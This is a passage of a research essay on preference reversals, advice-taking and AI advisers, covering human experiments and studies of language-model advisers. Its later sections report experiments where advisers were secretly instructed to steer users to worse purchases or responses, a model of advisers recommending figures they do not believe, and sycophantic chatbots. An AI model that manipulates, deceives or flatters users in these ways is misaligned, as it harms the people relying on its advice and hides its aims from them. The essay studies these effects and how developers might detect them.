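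In another of Hsee's studies, students acted as employers hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average salaries the students offered.

| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
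| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students attended the university that had awarded the grades, so they knew what a 4.9 meant. Hsee asked them to rate how clear an idea they had of each feature on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs.

Comparing options side by side is sometimes plainly better than judging them separately, but Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* that neither method is reliable. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set is better because the broken pieces can be thrown away, and the preference reversed when people saw both sets. But a side-by-side comparison can also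 draw attention to a difference that will hardly affect the person afterwards. For example, two televisions on a shop wall may differ visibly in brightness, but the buyer will take only one home.

An agent that sends job advertisements one at a time and records which ones the user ignores is collecting separate evaluations. Salary is easy to judge alone, because she knows what she earns now. A job's effect on her evenings is harder to judge until she has another job to compare it with. The record of ignored advertisements would then exaggerate how much she cares about pay. This is a reason to raise the weight on family time inferred from her choices, though the experiments do not show by how much. Based on the experiments, one quick check would be to show her some of the rejected jobs again in pairs.

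### Choosing for now and choosing for later

Timing changes rankings too. Psychologists distinguish what people want at the moment from what they think they should choose. *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (Danziger, Montal and Barkan, 2012) cites a 2008 finding by Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman that people are more likely to pick the "should" option the later they expect the choice to take effect. When it takes effect at once, they tend to pick the "want" option.

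Katherine Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman looked for the same pattern in the records of real companies. At an online grocer, customers who ordered further ahead of delivery bought a larger share of "should" foods such as vegetables and a smaller share of "want" foods such as ice cream. At a DVD rental company, customers took longer to return documentaries and other worthy films than entertaining ones, which suggests that they put off watching them. These customers were spending their own money, unlike many laboratory participants. But the grocery customers decided for themselves how far ahead to order, and their orders may have served different purposes. Someone who orders five days ahead may be planning a week of meals, while someone who orders for tomorrow may have friends coming.

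A personal agent often receives instructions in advance and observes behaviour on the spot. "Buy healthier food from now on" is a choice for later, and adding ice cream to tonight's order is a choice for now. The instruction and the habit could differ because of this timing alone, even if the person reported both honestly. The earlier choice is not necessarily the wiser one, as in the case that Bernheim and Rangel discuss. People who plan a month of salads may not consider how tired they will be on a Thursday evening.

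### When one option is certain

Rankings can also reverse between two choices, with no price or statement involved. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent took the certain amount. They then divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and 65 per cent preferred the larger prize.

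No single set of values can produce both answers if people maximise expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Let *u* be the value of a sum of money, with *u*(0) = 0. Taking the certain 3,000 implies

*u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000)

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × *u*(3,000) > 0.2 × *u*(4,000)

so anyone who prefers the certain 3,000 in the first choice should also prefer the 3,000 in the second. Economists call the actual pattern the common-ratio effect, because the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people give extra weight to certainty, which only the first choice offers.

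They also described the second choice in two stages. People had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and they had to choose before the first stage began. The overall odds were again 25 and 20 per cent, but 78 per cent now chose the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the smaller prize as certain.

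An adviser can describe the same uncertain prospects in different ways. Suppose a man has a one-in-four chance of a work visa. With the visa, one employer will certainly hire him and a better one will do so with a probability of 80 per cent, but he can apply to only one. His adviser can tell him that his overall chances are 25 and 20 per cent, or it can ask which employer he would pick if he got the visa. Both descriptions are accurate, but he may well choose differently under each. If he does, an adviser that judged him cautious from one answer would be wrong about the other.

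### The weights people report and the weights they use

Stated weights are partly reports of how a person decides, and psychologists have checked such reports. They usually show someone a few dozen cases, such as patients' files or job applications, that differ on the same handful of features. The person rates each case, and the psychologists use a statistical technique called regression to find the weights that best reproduce the ratings. They can then compare these weights with the ones the person claims to use.

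In a 1971 review of this research, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people regularly overestimated how much they relied on minor features and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. One proposed explanation is that people remember having considered every feature at some point but do not notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at a time.

Weights fitted by regression cannot easily separate the effects of pay and hours on someone's choices if the best-paid jobs in the sample also have the longest hours. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found in 1989 that many people could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's, so people may know more about how they decide than they can put into numbers.

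For the woman with two offers, correcting the usual error could favor either job. Suppose the minor feature, interesting work, has a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the other two weights grow in proportion. If she was right that family time matters most, its weight becomes 0.59 and job A's lead grows from 0.6 to 0.9. If pay matters most and those two weights are swapped, job B leads by 1.0. Her adviser could find out which is true by asking her to rate thirty invented jobs in which pay and hours vary independently. The resulting weights would describe how she rates jobs on a screen, which is closer to choosing a job than stating weights is, but still a different task.

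### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

A formula fitted to a person's judgements can be slightly more accurate than the person. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test results to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then used it to judge the same patients. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' judgements had one of 0.31.

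The likely reason is consistency. A psychologist who is tired, or has just seen an unusual patient, may judge the same test results differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. If a judge's departures from the formula are pure noise, then

judge's accuracy = (correlation between judge and model) × (model's accuracy)

where accuracy is the correlation with the truth. A judge whose ratings correlate 0.8 with the model, for example, is only 80 per cent as accurate as the model.

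This is an argument for an adviser that applies a person's policy consistently. Someone choosing among two hundred apartments will judge the last fifty less carefully than the first fifty, while a program that has learned her policy will apply it the same way to all of them. For a similar reason, Milli and colleagues' robot that infers a person's preferences does better than one that obeys orders.

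The fact that a model of psychologists' judgments outperforms the psychologists is little evidence that their weights are right. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed this in 1974 by replacing the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. On Goldberg's patients, the random weights achieved an average correlation of 0.30, about the same as the models of the psychologists, and equal weights achieved 0.34. The psychologists' particular weights therefore contributed almost nothing to the improvement, and a consistent formula with someone else's weights would have done as well.

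Weights matter more when someone chooses from a shortlist. If one apartment is cheaper, larger and closer to work than another, any sensible weights will favour it. But people drop the clearly worse options early, and the ones that remain tend to be good in different ways. This is true of the two jobs, so a small change in the weight on family time changes which one ranks first. An adviser with rough weights can therefore be very useful for reducing two hundred apartments to five, but unreliable for picking one of the five.

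Goldberg could also check the answers against a diagnosis, but there is no similar way to check which job was right for the user. He derived his formulas from the psychologists' judgements rather than from their descriptions of how they judged, so his results support copying what a person does at least as much as following what the person says. A consistent model of the user's choices would also copy her systematic errors, while removing the occasional lapses that might have led her to a better job.

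### What people advise and what they choose

An adviser could also recommend what most people would recommend to a friend. Those recommendations differ from what people choose for themselves. Laura Kray and Richard Gonzalez found in 1999 that people deciding for themselves spread their attention fairly evenly over the features of a job or a course, while advisers tended to rely on one important feature. Dana and Cain report in *Advice versus choice* (2015) that advisers do this even when the people they advise weight the features equally.

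Danziger and colleagues found that advice is also more idealistic than people's own choices. In one study, 115 students considered two partners for an assignment worth 40 per cent of a course grade. Ben usually finished his work on time but did not always make people feel comfortable expressing their views, and Adam was the reverse. Adam was chosen by 52 per cent of students when they were deciding for themselves, but recommended by 76 per cent when they were advising a student they had met through friends. Advisers rated a good atmosphere as more important than choosers did (7.7 against 6.8 out of 10) and punctuality as slightly less important (6.9 against 7.4).

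Danziger and colleagues attribute this to psychological distance. People focus on goals and principles when a decision is distant, and on practical obstacles when it is close. Advisers became more pragmatic when the researchers first asked them to consider what they would choose themselves. Two more studies found the same difference in decisions with real consequences.

Advice can also be more cautious than the adviser's own choices. Dana and Cain describe a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which people were more cautious for others than for themselves, but only when the other person could lose something. They also describe a survey in which female gynaecologists advised patients to have mammograms earlier and more often than they did themselves. One explanation is that people blame advisers for losses more than they credit them for gains. But people encourage others to take social risks, such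 as asking someone out, that they would avoid themselves.

A person who writes down her values long before a decision is in some ways advising her future self. She sees few of the obstacles and may focus on one admirable goal. This would explain why stated values so often sound better than choices, even if both are sincere. An AI adviser that steers her towards her stated values may therefore repeat a bias already present in human advice.

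Considering a choice from another person's position does not reliably make people more consistent either. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2017), in *Improving one's choices by putting oneself in others' shoes*, gave 115 students two versions of the same choice. In one, they received €20 and could add €5 for certain or take a 25 per cent chance of adding €20. In the other, they received €40 and could lose €15 for certain or take a 75 per cent chance of losing €20. In both versions, the safe option left them with €25, and the gamble gave them a 25 per cent chance of ending with €40 and a 75 per cent chance of ending with €20. Among students who chose without making a prediction first, 47 per cent took the safe option when the choice was framed as a gain and gambled when it was framed as a loss. Among those who first predicted what another student would do, 42 per cent did so, and the difference was not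 significant.

### Reversals in AI advisers

AI advisers do not get tired and can multiply a prize by its probability, which might help them correct these errors. In a 2026 experiment, four language models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) answered questions like Lichtenstein and Slovic's. The experiment used 28 pairs of bets, plus eight pairs in which one bet was simply better. For each pair, three separate calls asked a model which bet it preferred, what price it would put on the safer bet and what price it would put on the riskier one. With three question formats, two levels of reasoning and ten repetitions, there were 25,920 calls in total.

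Because each call started afresh, the experiment compared how often a model gave each answer. Let *c* be the share of calls in which the model chose the safer bet, and *v* the chance that it priced the safer bet higher. The inconsistency rate is the chance that a random choice and a random pair of prices disagree:

*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*

If a model chooses the safer bet 80 per cent of the time but prices it higher only 35 per cent of the time, and the two are independent, its choices and prices will favour different bets at a rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

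In the main format, the models' choices and prices disagreed 48.4 per cent of the time on average at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest. Random answers would disagree 50 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a human-like reversal is the direction of the disagreements. Most came from choosing the safer bet and pricing the riskier one higher, which accounted for 38.9 of the 48.4 points at the lowest settings and 25.4 of the 30.7 at the highest. Because *c* and *v* differ, some disagreement is unavoidable however the answers are matched up. That minimum fell only from 34.2 to 27.1 per cent, so more reasoning removed much of the randomness but less of the underlying reversal. The models were seldom inconsistent when one bet was simply better.

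The models may have learned this pattern from human writing, including descriptions of the original experiments. The results do not show what a model would do if it answered all three questions in one conversation. The cause may not matter much to a user, because an agent that ranks her job offers on Monday and scores them out of 100 on Tuesday may favour different jobs, even if neither she nor the offers have changed.

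An AI adviser can also make a person's inconsistency worse. The Behavioural Insights Team tested this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants imagined subscribing to a magazine. They could have the online edition for $59 or the print and online editions together for $125. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125, which is worse than getting both for the same price. A decoy should not affect the choice between the other two options, but marketers use one to make the similar, better option look attractive.

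Adding the decoy cut the share of people who chose the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI, and by about 30 points among people who first saw advice from a helper based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The helper's advice changed when the decoy was added. With two options, it could describe the expensive one as a pricing trick, which favoured the cheap one. With three, it could correctly identify the decoy and then recommend the expensive bundle, which the decoy is designed to make more attractive, as the most logical choice.

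The same helper did well on other problems. In one, participants had paid for a hotel meeting room and then learned of a better room that was free. When the non-refundable payment was large rather than small, the share who stuck with the hotel rose by 29 percentage points without AI and by 16 with the helper's advice. The helper also made people's estimates depend much less on an irrelevant number. A model can work out the right answer to these problems, but the right magazine subscription depends on the reader.

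All these choices were hypothetical, and the groups may not have been comparable by the end. Among people who started, 94 per cent of those without AI finished, compared with 70 per cent of those who had to wait for the helper's advice. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, this difference could account for some of the effects or even reverse them.

### What is left for an adviser to find

An adviser that averages a stated weight with a choice-based one assumes that both estimate one true weight. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky describe a different view, that people construct preferences when asked for them. If that is right, the woman may have had no exact weight on family time until the assistant asked for numbers, and she might have given a different one if it had asked her to compare pairs of jobs. Her choice of B would depend just as much on how the offers were presented to her, so neither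 her statement nor her choice would be a neutral measure of a fixed preference.

The form of a question influences people's rankings most when the options are close in value, and an adviser is most likely to find a gap between a person's values and choice in those cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the expected values of their bets, so the question could easily change the ranking. The experiments therefore do not show that people have no stable preferences. A woman who would hate to miss evenings with her children will probably turn down a job with night shifts however anyone describes it.

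The adviser can test how close the job offers are for the user by asking in more than one way. If she picks B when she sees the offers together, rates it higher when she sees each alone, and still wants it when she imagines starting in six months, the form of the question probably does not explain her choice. If her answers differ, calculating more precisely from any one of them will not settle which job she prefers, and the adviser should tell her that her ranking depends on how it asks.

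## Advice-taking experiments

If the woman's ranking of the two jobs depends on how her adviser asks, it may also depend on what the adviser says next. In dozens of published studies, psychologists have measured how far people shift their answers towards advice. Most of these studies used questions with a correct answer, such as the distance between two cities, so their results apply only loosely to a choice between jobs. More recent experiments use moral dilemmas and everyday decisions, and in one the adviser has a hidden aim.

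### The judge–advisor procedure

In 1995, Sniezek and Buckley introduced the *judge–advisor system*, an experimental set-up in which one party (the judge) decides after hearing a recommendation from another (the advisor). As *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* explains, the judge typically neither knows nor meets the advisor. A standard trial has three steps:

1. The judge answers a question alone, for example by estimating the distance between two cities.
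2. The judge sees the advisor's answer, usually on a screen.
3. The judge gives a final answer, sometimes with a bonus for accuracy.

Because the judge answers twice, researchers can see how much the advice changed the answer. An AI system can take the adviser's place with no other change to the procedure. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions from short profiles, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. Participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, read predictions and explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and then predicted again. Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single adviser, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too heavily on advisers that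 agreed with each other, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

Making a judgment before seeing advice may itself protect people from being misled. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a 2026 experiment with trainee teachers. Judge–advisor experiments include this first step, but someone who asks a chatbot "Which job should I take?" skips it, so the experiments may understate how much AI advice influences people in ordinary use.

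### How far people move

The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman expects job B to take up 4 of her evenings a month, her adviser estimates 10, and she revises her estimate to 6. Her weight of advice is (6 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.33. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 4 and 1 if she had accepted 10.

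Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined results from 17,296 people and found that they moved an average of 39 per cent of the way from their initial judgement towards the advice. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because there were signs that studies with small effects had gone unpublished. Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture made no detectable difference, but descriptions of the adviser did. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37 per cent towards those described neutrally and 48 per cent towards apparent experts.

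Psychologists often treat 0.5 as the rational figure. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving a weight *w* to the advice multiplies the average squared error by

(1 − *w*)² + *w*²

which is smallest, at 0.5, when *w* is 0.5. At 0.39 it is 0.52, so people who always moved 39 per cent of the way would get nearly the full benefit. But the same average could come from people who accept the advice outright 39 per cent of the time and ignore it otherwise. The formula then gives 1 in every case, which means no benefit at all. Real behaviour is a mixture. When Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice-taking studies, the answers fell into three clusters: people who ignored the advice, people who adopted it and people who compromised.

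People also discount advice that is far from their own view. One of the experiments in Himmelstein's reanalysis asked people to estimate distances between European capitals and varied how far the advice was from their first answers. They gave less weight to advice that was very far from their own estimate, and also to advice that was very close to it, which gave them little reason to change anything. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) attributes the discounting of distant advice to an egocentric bias that leads people to overweight their own opinions. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* traces discounting in general to confidence in one's first answer combined with little trust in the advice. Distance can lower that trust, because someone confident in an answer will take a very different one as a sign that the adviser is wrong. Discounting distant advice is sometimes sensible.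 For example, a person who thinks Paris is 1,100 kilometres from Rome should not move 39 per cent of the way towards an adviser who says it is 5,000.

If people discount advice about their values when it is far from their own view, as they do with advice about cities, they will discount an AI adviser most when it points out a large gap between their stated values and their choices. For example, a woman who gives family time a weight of 0.8 and hears that her choices imply 0.2 has the most to learn from the comparison, but she is also the most likely to conclude that the software has misunderstood her.

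An adviser that cares about the user's final answer could exploit the weight of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who knows how much weight a person gives to advice and picks the recommendation that will bring the person's final answer to a target. Suppose the woman says 0.50 for family time, her adviser believes the right figure is 0.35, and her weight of advice is 0.39. An honest recommendation of 0.35 would move her only to 0.44. To move her to 0.35, the adviser would have to recommend about 0.12, a figure it doesn't believe. The model assumes that her weight of advice stays the same however extreme the recommendation is, but the capital-cities experiment suggests that it would fall.

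Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people. In rounds with advice from both a company's AI and a personal AI, participants gave only about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

### Advice on taste and values

Averaging makes people more accurate because independent errors partly cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to how much the woman values family time. A stranger can estimate the distance to Rome as well as she can, but averaging her priorities with the stranger's would produce preferences that belong to neither of them. An adviser can still help by supplying a fact, such as a clause about weekend work, or by reminding her of something she has said or done. It can also just pressure her, and the weight of advice would be the same in all these cases.

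Bailey and colleagues found that people take more advice on matters of opinion. When they had no useful information about the adviser, they moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on objective questions and 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain ones. This difference could change which job the woman should take. Suppose she says her weight on family time is 0.50, but her adviser reports that her past choices imply 0.35. Job B is better if the weight is below 0.425, halfway between the two. If she moves 35 per cent of the way towards the adviser's figure, she ends at 0.45 and should take job A, but if she moves 55 per cent, she ends at 0.42 and should take job B.

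However, the subjective questions in the meta-analysis include stock forecasts and ratings of service providers, which are not much like personal values. Bailey and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people took less advice on matters of personal taste than on difficult factual questions. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether people are easier or harder to persuade about what matters to them.

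Experiments with AI advisers have also had mixed results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision, some of them moral or subjective. On average, AI advice moved people away from the option they had first leaned towards, even though the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and favoured considerations that supported that option. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect. Most experts Schwardmann surveyed had predicted a different result.

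Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no such influence on charitable donations, which cost participants real money. Participants discussed the decision with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. The two results may be compatible, because advice could make generous people give less and reluctant people give more without changing the average donation.

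### Choosing an adviser by its reasons

An adviser can agree with a person's decision, their reasons, both or neither. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of agreement people want. The 121 participants, all in the United States or Britain, first completed a standard questionnaire that asked how similar they were to each of 21 people with different values. The researchers used the answers to score each participant on values such as achievement, security, independence and care for people close to them.

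Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each a conflict between two of these values. In one, the user must decide whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. The researchers assumed that participants favoured the option linked to the value they had scored higher on. Three chatbots, called Blue, Green and Pink, gave advice on every dilemma, and each followed the same pattern throughout for a given participant. The table below shows how they advised someone who scored higher on care for others than on achievement. Participants were also asked which chatbot they would consult about a similar decision, and the last column shows how often they picked each kind of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

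| What the adviser shares with the participant | Recommendation | Reason | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Going shows competence and strengthens your reputation | 29% |

The adviser that shared only the participant's reasons led both of the others by a statistically significant margin. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view if it starts from what they care about. If so, people may also value an adviser that points out conflicts between their values and choices, because it too uses their own values to question a decision.

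The result is modest, though. Participants picked the favourite of the three advisers about 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The experiment also had no fourth adviser that disagreed with both the participant's choice and their values, so it cannot show whether people wanted an opposing recommendation based on their own values or would have liked any opposing recommendation. When two advisers recommended the same option, people had no clear preference for the one that shared their reasons.

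A more serious limit is that participants never said what they would do. The researchers calculated the "aligned" decision from the questionnaire, but people often choose against their stated values. Someone who scores high on care for others might still plan to stay home to work. The adviser in the first row would then recommend what that person already planned to do and give a reason that makes it sound caring. Some of the 40 per cent may therefore have wanted a challenge, and others an excuse. Asking participants for their own decision before showing them advice, as judge–advisor experiments do, would have separated the two groups.

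In the last part of the experiment, participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend. Six tasks, including answering an apology, dividing a charitable donation and screening job candidates, came in two versions. In one, the participant would only consult the adviser, and in the other the adviser would act for the participant. For five other tasks, the adviser would draft a reply to a friend that the participant could edit. Participants could now also refuse all three advisers.

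| Adviser's role | Refused every adviser |
|---|---|
| Advise on the task | 12% |
| Draft a message for review | 27% |
| Act for the participant | 38% |

The comparison between advising and acting is the most reliable, because both used the same six tasks. Even though one of the three advisers matched the participant's measured values in both its decisions and its reasons, people refused to let any of them act 38 per cent of the time. People with stronger values, measured by the difference between their scores on the competing values, were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. For drafts, refusals rose from 16 per cent in the third of participants with the weakest values to 41 per cent in the third with the strongest.

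The preference for an opposing recommendation disappeared in these tasks. Among people who accepted an adviser, the one that matched both their decisions and their reasons gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that matched only their reasons, but it had no significant lead for any role. People may enjoy hearing an opposing view when they still control the outcome, but want it less from an agent that will act on it. The change could also have occurred because participants saw the advice in the first part but had to guess at it in the second.

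All these choices were hypothetical, and people may judge advice differently when they have to live with the consequences. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people rated AI and human advice about equally when they were bystanders, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it.

Park and colleagues' materials also show that an adviser can easily attach a person's values to any recommendation. For each dilemma, a language model used the same value to argue for both options, and human checkers could usually recognise the value in both arguments. Such reasons can be persuasive. In an experiment with 167 people, listed by the Social Science Research Council, participants agreed with an AI's advice more often when its explanation matched the criteria they seemed to use themselves, though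 not in a high-stakes task. If an adviser tells the woman that job B is right "because family comes first", the reason shows that the adviser has read her profile, but not that the profile led to the recommendation.

### Recommending an option or leaving the choice open

An adviser that respects the user's right to decide might set out the facts and recommend nothing. Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020), in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, found that people often think less of experts who do this. Across six experiments with 3,867 people, they compared experts who explained the options and left the choice to the client with experts who gave the same explanation and then recommended one option. The researchers call such a recommendation paternalism, but it is much milder than an agent declining job B on the woman's behalf, because the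 client still makes the decision.

In the first experiment, 196 people imagined having to choose between two medical procedures with different risks. Those whose doctor made a recommendation rated the doctor as more competent (5.08 against 4.68 out of 7) and more helpful (4.58 against 4.04) than those whose doctor did not, and no less ethical. When other participants compared the two kinds of doctor, 67.5 per cent chose the one who made a recommendation. But in a survey of 127 physicians, about half thought patients would prefer a doctor who left the decision to them.

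The difference didn't depend on whether the patient had asked what to do, but it shrank when the expert put more effort into helping the client decide. In a later experiment, the gap in perceived helpfulness halved, from 0.76 to 0.38 points, when experts also talked clients through similar cases and what earlier clients had chosen. An AI adviser could leave the choice open and still help the woman decide by explaining what each job would mean for her evenings and asking which outcome she would regret more.

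In the last experiment, 805 participants made real choices between two raffles and could pay their adviser up to 10 cents. Overall, recommending a raffle did not affect an adviser's ratings or pay. Participants who found the choice difficult preferred an adviser who recommended a raffle, but this preference was weaker, and sometimes reversed, among those who found it easy.

The woman has already picked job B, so an adviser that recommends A is contradicting her choice. Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann studied this kind of situation in *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004). They found that when unsolicited advice contradicted people's first impression of the options, some people deliberately chose against it rather than just ignoring it. The explanation is *reactance*, resistance to a recommendation because it feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose.

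This result and Kassirer and colleagues' finding on unasked-for advice conflict less than they seem to. The patient in the medical scenarios was torn between two procedures, so there was little preference for the doctor's recommendation to contradict. Kassirer and colleagues also measured what people thought of the adviser, while Fitzsimons and Lehmann measured what people chose. A sensible adviser would first find out whether the user already has a preference, because recommending A may be welcome to someone who is stuck but counterproductive for someone who has just said she is taking B.

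Most judge–advisor research also leaves reactance unrecorded. If the woman first expects job B to take up 4 evenings, is told 10 and lowers her estimate to 3, her weight of advice is (3 − 4) / (10 − 4) = −0.17. Bailey and colleagues explain that researchers typically record such negative values as zero, as if the judge had ignored the advice. Suppose one person moves 60 per cent of the way towards the advice and another moves 40 per cent in the opposite direction. Their average weight of advice is 0.1, but the recorded average is 0.3. Bailey and colleagues think this matters little for numerical estimates, since most final answers fall between the first estimate and the advice. It could matter more for advice that tells people they are not living by their values, because that is more likely to offend them than an estimate of the distance to Rome.

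### Advisers with a hidden aim

In all these experiments the adviser either meant well or had no particular goal. On September 14, 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an experiment with advisers that were secretly working against the user. An earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in full. Each of the 233 participants considered three situations, involving either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation came with a description of a user's needs and four options, one of which the researchers designed to be best. The worse purchases included one over the user's budget and one with a low upfront price but a costly subscription. The worse responses to emotional problems included avoidance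 and self-blame.

Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. All three advisers ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. The neutral adviser was instructed to serve the user. The second was instructed to steer the user to one particular worse option. It would earn 100 points for that option, 50 for either of the other worse options and nothing for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

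| Situation and adviser | Moved to a worse option | Moved to the best option | Called the adviser helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% |
| Purchases, hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% |
| Purchases, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% |
| Emotional problems, hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% |
| Emotional problems, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% |

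The abstract of the same version gives slightly different purchase figures, 62.3 per cent with the hidden aim and 35.8 per cent with the neutral adviser. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports that the hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight.

The list of tactics added little to the adviser's influence. A model with a goal and a score to maximise could influence people without it. Few participants noticed the hidden aim. Among those discussing purchases, 13.2 per cent of people whose adviser had only the hidden aim mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 28.9 per cent of those whose adviser also had the tactics. Among those discussing emotional problems, the figures were 8.1 and 9.7 per cent.

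Participants were choosing for an imaginary user and risked nothing, so they may have given in more easily than they would have when spending their own money. The experiment also tested deliberate manipulation, whereas an ordinary adviser is more likely to have unintended preferences. But even participants with the neutral adviser moved to a worse purchase more than a quarter of the time.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

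A developer who wants to know whether an adviser serves its users' values will be tempted to ask the users. The ratings in Sabour and colleagues' experiment show how little one would learn. Suppose an adviser on purchases is equally likely to be neutral or to have the hidden aim, and a user calls it helpful. The chance that it is neutral rises from 50 per cent to

0.975 / (0.975 + 0.868) = 53 per cent

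For emotional problems, the figure rises only to 50.2 per cent. A survey of thousands of users could detect a fall from 97.5 to 86.8 per cent, but only if the developer knew what an honest adviser would score. For emotional problems, there is almost no fall to detect.

Complaints are more informative. For purchases, 13.2 per cent of people with the hidden-aim adviser did not call it helpful, compared with 2.5 per cent of those with the neutral adviser. By the same calculation, one such rating raises the chance of a hidden aim from 50 to 84 per cent. Each group had only about forty people, so the 2.5 per cent is a single person and the 84 per cent estimate is very rough. The great majority of people who received bad advice never complained.

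Satisfaction also fails as a measure of good advice because people judge advice by what they want afterwards, and the advice may have changed what they want. A larger survey cannot fix this. The woman will take job B if an adviser persuades her that she has underrated pay, or job A if it persuades her that she has underrated her evenings. In either case she will feel understood and review the adviser well, whatever her reflective preference was. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users about their satisfaction, but this avoids the problem only as long as the content doesn't change the standard by which users judge it.

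People also rate advisers more highly for qualities that have little to do with the user's values. Kassirer and colleagues chose the expert's recommendation at random in two experiments. In the first, people still rated the expert as more competent than one who made no recommendation. Flattery may also raise ratings. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which chatbots affirmed people's existing views 49 per cent more often than humans did. People liked this affirmation even though it left them less willing to apologise. However, Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice.

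Asking users whether the decision was their own doesn't solve the problem either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent to help them evaluate a policy. The analysts made four choices of method and a final recommendation. Each had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin. They followed the agent on 86 per cent of the choices of method, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half then rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts were experts making judgements in their own field, so they had more practice than someone choosing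 between two jobs.

The coin flip is a better check than a survey because it can detect influence that users don't notice. A developer could run a similar trial in which volunteers rank several invented jobs before hearing any advice, and a coin flip decides which of their top two the adviser argues for. If the volunteers' final choices followed the coin flip, the developer would know that the adviser was deciding for them, however highly they rated it. If the volunteers kept to their first rankings, they might still be repeating an early mistake, so the developer would also need to test whether they changed their choices when the adviser gave them a relevant new fact.

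## Experiments that show people their own inconsistency

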